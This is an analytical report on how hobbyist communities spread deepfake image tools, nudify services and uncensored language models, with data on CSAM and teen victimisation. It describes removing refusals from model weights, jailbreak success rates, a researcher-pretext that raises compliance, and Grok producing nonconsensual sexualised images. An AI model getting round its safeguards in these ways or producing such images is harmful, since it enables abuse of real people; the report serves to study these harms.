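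Besides tips, makers could earn Buzz from bounties, and Tensor.Art's early competitions offered cash prizes, according to 404 Media. Wang and colleagues also found links on model pages to sites where the makers charged for better versions, sets of images or custom training. One campaign, which covered 668 models on three sites, advertised a service that had completed 914 commissions. Another used deepfake and pornographic models to advertise a service for running large numbers of social media accounts. The 914 commissions did not necessarily involve real people, but they show that a free model can be an advertisement and that its maker's income may not appear in the hosting site's records.

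Payment may also help to get requests answered. Requesters awarded the prize in 84% of Civitai's bounties, whereas Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images on 4chan (0.4%) received a reply with the requested content. The comparison is rough because the researchers' software missed some replies, and because a bounty stays on display until its deadline while a 4chan thread soon disappears. But the gap is so large that the prize, or at least the organised marketplace around it, probably made some difference.

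Status and shared interest seem to motivate most uploaders more than money does. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and users could vote for models to feature in online generators. Wagner and Cetinic argue that rewards like these encouraged sensational content. On 4chan, where most people can't build a reputation under a name, about 90% of the reactions to a shared adapter were positive. Approval from other enthusiasts may be enough reason to share one.

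Some people want the pictures only for themselves. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make sexual images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them grow. Removing a leaderboard or tip jar from a hosting site might discourage someone who uploads for attention, but it would do little to stop someone who never intended to show the pictures to anybody.

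## How do shared tools and tutorials reduce the skill needed?

In 2018, making a fake sexual video of an actress took technical skill, a good graphics card and patience. Within a few years, an internet connection and a single photo were enough, according to Indicator (2025), a publication that tracks the nudify trade. Better models explain part of this change. The rest is the work of people who packaged the methods for others, usually in steps like these:

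1. A researcher or programmer publishes code that shows a method works. Using it takes someone who can read the code and repair it.
2. Volunteers turn the code into a maintained project that runs on ordinary computers.
3. Someone adds a graphical program, so users click on menus instead of typing commands.
4. Experienced users write guides or record videos about what to download and what tends to go wrong.
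5. Someone puts the method on a web page, such as a Hugging Face Space, and users no longer have to install anything.
6. A business sells the result. The customer uploads a photograph, pays, and never learns which model did the work.

The steps don't always come in this order, and people keep using earlier versions after later ones appear. Many of the people who do the early work have no interest in pornography.

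### Face-swap software

Face-swap software replaces one person's face in a video with another's. In 2017, Reddit users began putting the faces of famous women on porn performers, using an algorithm that one of them had posted anonymously. Their forum had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018 (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Many members moved to an independent site, MrDeepFakes, which showed videos and ran a forum with sections for technical help. It closed in May 2025 when a company it depended on stopped providing service.

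Meanwhile, volunteers had copied the algorithm to GitHub and built several projects on it. One popular project's GitHub page directed users to the MrDeepFakes forum for support, so people who only wanted help with the software ended up on a forum with people who used it to make pornography. Ding and colleagues describe such communities as an entry point, where newcomers learn from experienced users.

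Even with this help, face-swapping remained difficult. Cui and colleagues say that only a small number of skilled people could do it, and that these people mainly targeted female celebrities. In 2019, one app eliminated most of the steps by automatically undressing women in photographs. Its creator withdrew it within days of a public backlash, but other people posted versions of its code on GitHub, which programmers could build on.

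### Why the developers kept going

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 men who developed, moderated or used one of the GitHub face-swap projects. The project publicly opposed sexual misuse, and its rules said anyone who discussed sexual content on its chat server would be removed immediately. Its leaders refused to help people make pornography, but they kept improving the program and giving it away.

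One reason the leaders gave was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License. It lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires published adaptations to carry the same terms. The leaders said this left them with no control over what people did. Widder and colleagues point out that one of the leaders who complained about this had helped choose the licence. By then, though, changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

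The leaders had also discussed adding a filter against pornography, or a watermark. They decided against both because any programmer could delete them, and because they feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no filter and no moderators. One participant thought a restriction would still stop many people who want to make abusive pornography, though not the good programmers, because most of these people don't care how the software works and just want the result. This seems right, but a single good programmer could share an unrestricted copy with the others. The project never tried a filter, so nobody knows how long that would have taken.

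Several participants thought deepfakes would spread with or without their work, because other projects offered the same thing. That may be true of any single project, but together the projects help deepfakes spread. Others said they were only providing a tool, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Some hoped that more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust videos. That might help against political fakes, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues watch a fake video of her even though they know it is fake.

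Some participants also thought the software's difficulty kept out people with bad intentions. But one developer said he wanted to make this kind of AI as accessible as possible, and the leaders were working to make the results more realistic. If they succeeded, difficulty would no longer keep those people out.

The leaders discouraged misuse mainly by refusing support, but they did so inconsistently. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He tried to overlook this because the reports helped him fix bugs.

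Outside pressure changed how the project presented itself. Google had dropped it from search results, and GitHub had hidden it behind a login page without deleting any code. One leader said the public statement on ethics was a response to these measures, and he adopted a code of conduct partly because GitHub required one before it would remove the login page. The project may not be typical, because Widder and colleagues chose it for its community's unusual willingness to discuss ethics. Its leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a porn site without being punished.

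### Teaching on 4chan

Most of the recent evidence about teaching comes from 4chan. Medeiros and colleagues use "educators" to mean people who share tools and instructions or answer technical questions. Educators wrote only 1.3% of the posts in the study's data, but demand for what they offered was high. About three-quarters of the requests for resources were for adapters, models, prompts and other things that would let people make images themselves.

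Medeiros and colleagues looked at the 391 people who posted under a name to see whether teaching produces new image-makers. Of these, 172 posted generated images, including 71 who had first taken part in some other way, usually by chatting. Of those 71, 40 (56%) had interacted with an educator before they posted their first image. One user asked for help training an adapter, received a tutorial and later posted a first image.

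This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the teaching caused the change, because people who already intend to make images are more likely to look for a teacher. It would help to know how many of the named users who never made an image had also talked to educators, but the study doesn't report this.

Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people may learn to make images themselves because nobody answers their requests. They found almost no replies with the requested content, but Cui and colleagues matched faces in requests to faces in generated images on a different 4chan board and found that 22.6% of 16,876 requests received a response. Even there, more than three-quarters of requests apparently went unanswered, which gave the people who made them some reason to learn.

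Cui and colleagues also found that 17 of the 61 most active named image-makers gave practical advice on hardware, prompts or training adapters. The more than 80,000 posts contained links to only two full tutorials, but any number of people can use the same tutorial. Both covered the process from installing the software to producing a finished result, and neither required knowledge of machine learning. One was about making sexual images of real people. The other was a general tutorial for the video model Wan, and much of it explained how to cut the time needed to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to 5.

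The board that Cui and colleagues studied closed in May 2026. That month, the Take It Down Act began requiring American platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a report. The Act also makes it a crime to share such images, but doesn't cover someone who makes them and keeps them private. People who want to avoid legal trouble therefore have a reason to stop asking strangers for images and learn to make their own.

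Open Measures, a company that makes tools for tracking harmful content online, thinks shared tools and tutorials are reducing the skill needed to make harmful AI images. With the American Sunlight Project, it searched 4chan's Technology board for 41 terms related to AI images and found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September 2026. Users shared dozens of guides, mostly lists of links to AI tools and adapters with instructions for running them offline. The guides rarely mentioned sexual images of real people, but people who replied often said they wanted to make them.

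The 36,000 posts also include plenty of harmless discussion, so the total doesn't measure how many people were learning to make NCII. Open Measures ran narrower searches that added sexual terms, and the number of matching posts often rose at the same times as in the broad search. The published counts start on 20 May, around when the board closed and the law's removal rule took effect, so they can't show how much discussion there was before or which of the two events mattered more. New image models could also have caused some of the rise. The replies are better evidence than the totals because people stated their purpose in them.

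Model-sharing sites also carry instructions. The Oxford researchers found some in the descriptions of likeness models, and the settings published with pictures on Civitai can work as short tutorials even if nobody intended them to.

### From home computers to nudify services

People who use a nudify service need none of this knowledge. Researchers who studied 20 nudify websites write in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that people once had to search Reddit threads for models and code, or pay someone on a forum. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as 6 cents an image for such services today.

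Different forums seem to serve different steps in the process. Medeiros and colleagues counted 1,049 mentions of one model for making fake nudes on 4chan, but only 18 on the parts of Reddit they studied. Reddit had more promotion of finished products, with 3,683 posts and comments mentioning at least one of 54 commercial nudify apps. On 4chan, 30% of reactions to links to such products were negative. People who can run a model at home and control its settings have less use for these products.

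It's less certain that commercial nudify services grew out of hobbyists' work. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) describe about 200 nudify programs as built on open-source face-swap and undressing models. But a year later, Ding and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study of which models nudify services use, and that the services don't disclose this. The link is still plausible, since an open model is an obvious choice for a business that wants no outside filter.

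### GitHub's rule and the copies

In July 2019, GitHub disabled several projects derived from the withdrawn undressing app. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company didn't actively look for such material but did investigate reports. The Daily Dot reported that the apps kept spreading elsewhere.

GitHub introduced a more specific rule in May 2024. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, was due to release a list of companies that it accuses of enabling abuse on 10 April. In a letter about the list, NCOSE (2024) told GitHub that its enforcement was lax. On 18 April GitHub published *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which gave elections and several prominent cases of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as its reasons.

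GitHub's current rule covers any project designed or promoted for using AI to make NCII, CSAM or violent extremist material. Moderators consider the project's settings, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to, and the kind of help its maintainers give. The same face-swap code could therefore be acceptable with one set of instructions and forbidden with another.

GitHub's rule exempts general-purpose tools. In the public discussion of the proposal, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user objected that this would make the rule largely ineffective, since people often make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion. A GitHub employee replied that the aim was to limit tools that someone had set up for harm and offered to a mass audience. Trying to stop people from packaging general code for abuse is reasonable if the main concern is how many people can use a method.

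It is hard to tell how well GitHub enforces the rule. The developer of a popular face-swap program wrote in the discussion that GitHub had told him to remove links to the MrDeepFakes forum. In October 2024, NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* reported that GitHub had since taken down several projects, including this program. But in April 2025 Ding and Suresh still described it as on GitHub, with 17,200 stars (a kind of public bookmark). They may have used an old count, or the project may have returned.

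Ding and Suresh also report that a search for "deepfake" on GitHub found 7,200 projects, most of them for sexual content. The claim that most were for sexual content relies on an earlier letter from NCOSE, and such a search also finds software for detecting deepfakes. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many abusive tools the rule has missed.

Code can survive a removal because anyone who has downloaded it can post it elsewhere. By default, GitHub also lets outside organisations such as the Internet Archive save public projects for the long term, as it explains in *Persistence of public repositories*. An old copy is less useful than a maintained project, though, because nobody fixes it when other software changes and a beginner who gets stuck has nowhere obvious to ask. Removal can therefore raise the skill needed even if all the code survives, but no study has measured by how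 much.

### Why guides are harder to remove than files

A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a forbidden file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. This doesn't work well for a guide, because changing one word changes the hash but leaves the instructions the same. People can also translate a guide, read it aloud in a video or post it as a picture, as one educator did in the exchange that Medeiros and colleagues describe. Someone else in that exchange had saved a copy of a guide and replied with a new link to it.

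Many guides also have legitimate uses. The Wan tutorial would be just as helpful to someone animating a family photograph. Moderators who remove only guides that mention sexual images of real people will miss most of the guides Open Measures found, but removing every guide that could help an abuser would delete much of what ordinary hobbyists read. GitHub's approach of looking at context helps in some cases, such as when a guide links to a collection of celebrity adapters, but a writer can easily leave out such links and let readers ask for them in the replies.

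In the United States, the First Amendment limits what governments can do about tutorials, because it generally protects published instructions even if someone could use them to commit a crime. Courts have allowed exceptions, such as for a publisher who intends to help criminals, but that intent would be hard to prove against the writer of a general tutorial. According to 404 Media, critics have said that even the Take It Down Act, which deals with the images themselves, could discourage legitimate speech. The First Amendment doesn't stop private companies from removing guides, but sites can usually keep them if they want to.

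### Does openness help the people fighting abuse?

GitHub defends hosting code that has both good and bad uses by comparing it to computer security, where researchers study malicious software to learn how to stop it. In the discussion of the 2024 rule, the face-swap developer similarly argued that driving such projects underground would leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on. He also said he would now offer his next improvement only to selected customers.

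The work of Cui and colleagues is a useful test of this argument. They needed to find photographs in which someone had replaced only the clothes, and a commercial detector tended to classify these as real because most of each picture was real. So they took Google's openly released image classifier and fine-tuned it on 206 pictures, some genuine and some edited, using material from 4chan. It identified 2,363 further images, about 15% of all the sexual AI images they found. It scored perfectly in validation, but there were too few pictures to show much about how well it would work elsewhere.

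An open general-purpose classifier helped the researchers here. They trained the detector on pictures that abusers had already posted, not on the code of an undressing tool. Access to the tool would be more useful for studying a new method before its results spread, but a developer could give it to researchers without releasing it to everyone.

Better detection would also solve only part of the problem. Ding and Suresh note that many of these tools watermark their pictures or label them as fake, but the pictures still damage people's health, reputations and relationships. A detector can help a site find images to remove, but proving that an image is fake does little for the victim if everyone already knows it is.

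Widder and colleagues make a related distinction between harm from faults in a program and harm from its use. Open code makes faults easier to find. One participant recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed face-swap app, which is easier to do undetected when outsiders can't read the code. But a program that makes pornography of a real woman may be working as its developers intended, and reading the code won't reveal who is using it or on whom.

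## Do hobbyists also remove the safeguards of language models?

Yes, hobbyists have removed the safeguards of language models thousands of times. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That was only about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models that Bouchaud and Semenzin counted there that month, though many of those are not language models.

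### Why refusals are easy to remove

A chat model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Late in training, the developer teaches it to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some, such as how to build a bomb. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights along with everything else it learned, so anyone who has the weights can change them until the model refuses much less.

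People call a language model with its safeguards removed an uncensored model. It differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. A company that runs its own model can block jailbreaks it learns about, but an uncensored model is a changed file, so the safeguards stay off for everyone who downloads it.

Popular open models don't seem to be protected against having their safeguards removed. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tampered successfully with all 21 it tried, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of them from a large model for under $200. Until late 2025, the work still required someone who understood how language models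 work internally, but then a developer released a free program that does it automatically. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the process can take as little as a few minutes.

### How many there are and who makes them

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most useful count because it separates original work from copies. It found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which fit on ordinary computers. These totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

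At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. The automatic program seems to have attracted many of these people. Hobbyists published about 89 originals a month before it came out and about 338 a month afterwards, and they made more than half of the later ones with the program.

Copying is more centralised, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest of them takes public requests. Another, with 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that further copies keep such models available after a removal, but it doesn't say how many of these 936 remained available elsewhere.

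*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article by the group Tech Against Terrorism, reports that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of their release. They tend to choose popular models. At the start of 2024, about 1% of new uncensored models were built on Chinese base models. By the spring of 2025 the share was 55%, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen, and it has since stayed near half.

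Download figures are harder to interpret. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. But they included any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. The most downloaded, at almost 20 million, is an ordinary general model that never had them, and the top ten account for nearly half of all downloads. Only 8% were downloaded more than 10,000 times. Sokhansanj adds that one person may download the same model many times, such as whenever they rent a new server, so even accurate totals wouldn't show how many people use these models.

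The software that people build on uncensored models is better evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that ran or recommended such a model. Chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools 16%. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the projects as openly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the automatic program came out, when uncensored models were becoming much easier to install. As with image tools, the number of models may matter less than how easily a beginner can run one.

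### Why people want them

Sexual content is a common purpose of these models, as it is for image models. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by the purposes in their makers' tags and descriptions, and one model could have several. About 30% offered adult role-play, and 20% adult stories. Under 4% were for hacking, and a similar share covered medicine. Lin and colleagues call all of these purposes malicious, which seems too broad. Some of the role-play involved children, but an adult who writes erotica about fictional adults, or a novelist who wants to write a convincing murder scene, harms nobody.

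NPR reports that other users are tired of chatbots that refuse innocuous requests. The problem is probably worst in fields such as medicine and computer security, where a professional's question can look much like a criminal's. The developer of the automatic program also objects on principle. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

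Some people want uncensored models for work that protects others. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that these models can help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American research centre on terrorism, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks.

Privacy is a weaker reason for wanting a model that never refuses. Someone who runs an open model at home doesn't have to send their conversations to a company, even if the model's safeguards are intact.

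### What does the removal add to the danger?

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests but doesn't give it new knowledge or skills, and most tests measure only compliance. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. Modified models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as a measure of skill. A small model may comply with a request for malware but write code that doesn't work.

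Models with intact safeguards also comply with some harmful requests, especially when users don't admit what they are planning. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose.

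An uncensored model is usually no more skilled than its original and may be less so. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing safeguards can damage performance, especially in the largest models, while Sokhansanj cites research that found little loss on general tests. An uncensored model's danger depends heavily on what the base model could already do, and open base models are getting better at hacking fast. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

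GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2026, is the most worrying example so far. Anthropic tested whether it could write programs that exploit known security flaws in web browsers, and it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier and released only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. The security firm Irregular ran longer, multi-stage simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

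GLM-5.3 had few working safeguards for hobbyists to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An uncensored copy saves an attacker the small effort of using those techniques, but most of the danger was already present in the version Zhipu released. Removing the safeguards from a model with strong refusals would add much more danger. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed competitors to GLM-5.3 and so has an interest in this argument, though they also acknowledge that the model can help people who defend computer systems.

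An uncensored model can be useful to a criminal even if it isn't the strongest available. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that someone could develop ransomware by using an uncensored model together with a more capable one that still had its safeguards.

Tests on weapons are scarcer. In the most relevant one, Tech Against Terrorism compared 27 models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Only two models were uncensored, so at least seven of those nine still had whatever safeguards their developers had given them. The test is weak evidence about biological weapons, because it doesn't separate them from other kinds and the examples the article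 describes concern explosives. Removing a model's safeguards can't make it explain a pathogen it has no information about, which is why some researchers want developers to filter such material out of the training data.

Hunter worries more about the encouragement uncensored models give than the information they provide. Some of the models his centre demonstrated responded to a plan for a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other social contact. Even a small, outdated model could pose this danger, since it hardly depends on the model's knowledge.

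There is little public evidence of serious attacks so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in October 2026 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. This is only mildly reassuring, because a month is short and attackers have little reason to reveal which model they used. Criminals are certainly interested in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 32 related listings on three underground forums, where experienced users also taught newcomers to build their own substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

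### GPT-4chan and the rules since

In an early decision about a harmful language model, Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on 4chan posts. He started from GPT-J, an open model without proper safeguards, so his training added harmful behavior rather than removing refusals. He also connected the model to a chatbot that posted on 4chan more than 30,000 times before he shut it off.

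Gorwa and Veale quote a graduate student who tried GPT-4chan on Hugging Face four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racist slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

The company had no content policy covering such a case and no department to apply one. One anonymous user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". The objection has some merit, since researchers could have used GPT-4chan to develop detectors for hate speech. But the maker's purpose in designing a model seems to have mattered more than what others could do with it, since GPT-J was still on Hugging Face when Lin and colleagues did their study, even though it had reportedly powered a criminal chatbot.

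Hugging Face's written rules now make a similar distinction. They forbid content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A model that answers every question will help with hacking, but its maker may not have designed it for that purpose.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 without that label, which suggests a consistent rule against marketing models for hacking. But other people's models that advertised hacking also remained on the site, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference.

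Experts disagree about how much the hosting matters, and some have mixed views. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards on their own, but that it doesn't help to have uncensored models available to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

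Hugging Face has a clearer reason to remove a likeness model than an uncensored language model, because it can ask whether the person depicted consented. ConductAtlas records that Hugging Face's policy treats consent as "a core value" when the company judges new kinds of content. An uncensored language model doesn't depict anyone whose consent the site could check. Someone might later use it to scam a pensioner, but nobody can identify that victim when the maker uploads the file, and the pensioner may never learn that a model was involved. A site that wants to remove the file therefore has to argue from what someone might do with it, and much the same argument applies to the general model it came from.

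## How much real abuse depends on hobbyist models?

Download counts are a poor measure of abuse, because one user might download fifty adapters and never use them, while another uses a single adapter to make thousands of pictures of a neighbour. Tracing abuse back to the tools that produced it is more useful. Much of the evidence on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) points to open-weight models, but researchers mostly don't know which models teenagers use to make fake nudes of their classmates.

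### Child sexual abuse material

The most detailed counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for abuse images online and gets them removed. In 2025 it recorded 491 reports that contained realistic AI-generated abuse images or videos, up from 193 in 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Analysts found 8,029 illegal images and videos in the 2025 reports. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

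Still images apparently became less common in 2025. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. Its analysts say they have seen offenders switch to video as open video models came out, though they don't count these switches. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That comparison makes the growth look faster than it was, because 2025 was a low year for still images. The monthly rate was about 80% higher than in 2024.

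These numbers also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The IWF labels an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so it may be counting the most convincing fakes as photographs. AI-generated material is still a relatively small share of the abuse material that people report to the IWF, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026).

Open-weight models are the main tool in the offender communities that the IWF watches, because no company filters the prompts or keeps records. Some dark web forums ban members who try to make CSAM with online generators, because members worry that the police could trace them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on one forum. Some reproduced identified abuse victims, and others reproduced child actors, influencers or young athletes.

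Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, gave a similar account in a technical report. The people who make these models discuss them on the dark web but start out in ordinary communities such as Civitai, Hugging Face and YouTube. Their favourite base models are Flux and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and dark web users have mentioned hundreds of adapters and other models. One dark web board devoted to AI-generated CSAM had over 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026, although one person can have several.

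A forum that bans online generators will be full of people who run models at home, so its members are a poor guide to what other offenders use. In 2025 the IWF also found chatbot sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images alongside them, without users having to handle a model file. Members of the public had come across these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

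Even on the dark web, it is hard to separate hobbyists' contribution from that of base-model developers. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates a major increase in misuse to the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022. Companies and researchers released those models, and hobbyists then added easier software, tutorials and adapters that offenders could also use.

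Offenders train many of the worst adapters themselves, on abuse images, and exchange them on forums that ordinary hosting sites don't control. But on ordinary sites, Wang and colleagues found 1,105 models whose pages advertised minors in sexual contexts. The IWF reports that some newer models can imitate a child from a single picture without an adapter. If that continues, offenders will depend less on adapters but just as much on open base models.

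Adapters can also harm people whose physical abuse ended long ago. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser took pictures of her when she was between three and eight. Offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and shared the adapters for free, so others can still make new abuse images of her now that she is in her twenties. Fortune (2026) reports that offenders can also start from an innocent photograph, such as one on a school football team's web page, and turn it into abuse material within minutes.

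It is less certain that AI images lead to more physical abuse. The IWF argues that they may, and cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing CSAM. But the survey was about CSAM in general, and people who already want such contact may be more likely to view it. The IWF also says there is no evidence that AI images give offenders a harmless substitute, as some people claim.

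### Nudify services

Many people who make fake nudes never look for a model. Thorn (2025), an American non-profit that develops technology to protect children, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Only 2%, or about two dozen people, admitted making a deepfake nude. Thorn reports that most of them had learned about the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. The group is small, but the finding is what one would expect from teenagers with no particular interest in AI.

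Nudify services have a large audience. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harm, found that YouTube and X sent them over 5.7 million users between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's AI-written summary, *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse*. Many may have left without making an image, but the figure also omits anyone who arrived from a search engine, Telegram or another site.

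X accounts promote these services openly. *Sexualized images on X*, by Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, describes accounts that offer to undress people in photographs, rank the available services or run competitions for free credits. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people, reported a post to X that asked whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. X replied that the post broke no rules. Obvious nudify tools were hard to find in Apple's and Google's app stores. The stores may have improved since Thorn's survey, or the apps may now disguise their purpose better.

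It is much harder to find out what these services run on. Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had identified the models they use. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, points out that offenders can build nudify tools from open models. Marsh says that general-purpose AI from companies such as OpenAI has made the services fairly simple to develop. Each could be right about some services. Even a service that uses an open base model may depend little on hobbyists if its operators adapted the model themselves.

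The IWF noticed in 2025 that nudify services had begun to make sexual videos from a single photograph. Several open video models came out the same year, so the services may well have adopted them, but the timing doesn't prove that they did.

### Grok

In early 2026, an AI company's own product made large numbers of sexualised images of real people with no help from hobbyists. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on X, generated pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis without their consent. The IWF cites a Guardian article on a study that found Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. This figure isn't comparable with the IWF's own counts, because "sexualised" is a much broader category than "illegal".

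Users didn't need an adapter, an expensive graphics card or a tutorial to make these pictures with Grok. xAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could have refused the requests. According to Marsh, X blamed users for what they asked Grok to do.

xAI later promised to crack down on explicit content. In June 2026, however, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of prominent women, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the ones that WIRED had found. Hobbyists' likeness models also mostly depict famous women, so a company's product can partly replace them.

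Grok appealed much less to the offenders the IWF watches. In January 2026 one of them posted 16 images on a dark web forum and claimed to have made them with Grok. The IWF judged three illegal under British law, but it couldn't verify that they came from Grok. Most users of these forums seemed reluctant to try Grok, because a large company could identify them and they might be arrested.

The episode is strong evidence that people would still make sexual images of others without consent if hobbyists stopped sharing models, but weaker evidence that hobbyists' models don't matter. A company can restrict its product for everyone at once when governments or customers complain, whereas an open model on someone's computer keeps working. Open models therefore remain available to people a company has refused, and to people who would never risk asking a company.

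### How many young people are victims?

Surveys can estimate how common the abuse is, but not how much of it involves hobbyist models, because victims rarely know which model the abuser used.

Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025, and asked only the 657 teenagers about deepfake nudes. Of these, 4% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 7% said they had seen one of another child or teenager, and 2% said they had made one. Another 13% weren't sure whether they had seen one. Thorn's survey a year earlier found that 6% of teenagers were victims, but 4% of this sample is only about 26 people, so the apparent fall could easily be chance. The sample also wasn't random, because Thorn recruited the children through parents who had signed up for survey panels, and some victims may not have wanted to tell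 a researcher.

Among the teenagers Thorn surveyed, 5% of boys but only 2% of girls said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. This is surprising because girls made up 97% of the children whose sex analysts recorded in the AI images the IWF assessed in 2025. Boys are frequent targets of sexual blackmail, which might explain some of the difference, but with so few victims in Thorn's sample, it may not mean much.

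A George Mason University survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 18 produced a far higher estimate, according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*. The Jerusalem Post reports that 36.3% of them said someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without consent. "Sexualised" may cover more than the realistic nudes that Thorn counted, but the figure is still hard to believe as a national rate. If a third of teenagers were victims, almost every student should know of one. Yet other surveys that Common Sense Media (2026) summarises found that only 13% of young people personally knew a victim of deepfake nudes, and that 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of someone connected to their school.

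A rate of a few percent fits better with international research. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF and others in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of these countries, one child in 25 said this. Thorn asked whether it had ever happened, so the rates aren't equivalent, but both imply roughly one victim in a typical classroom.

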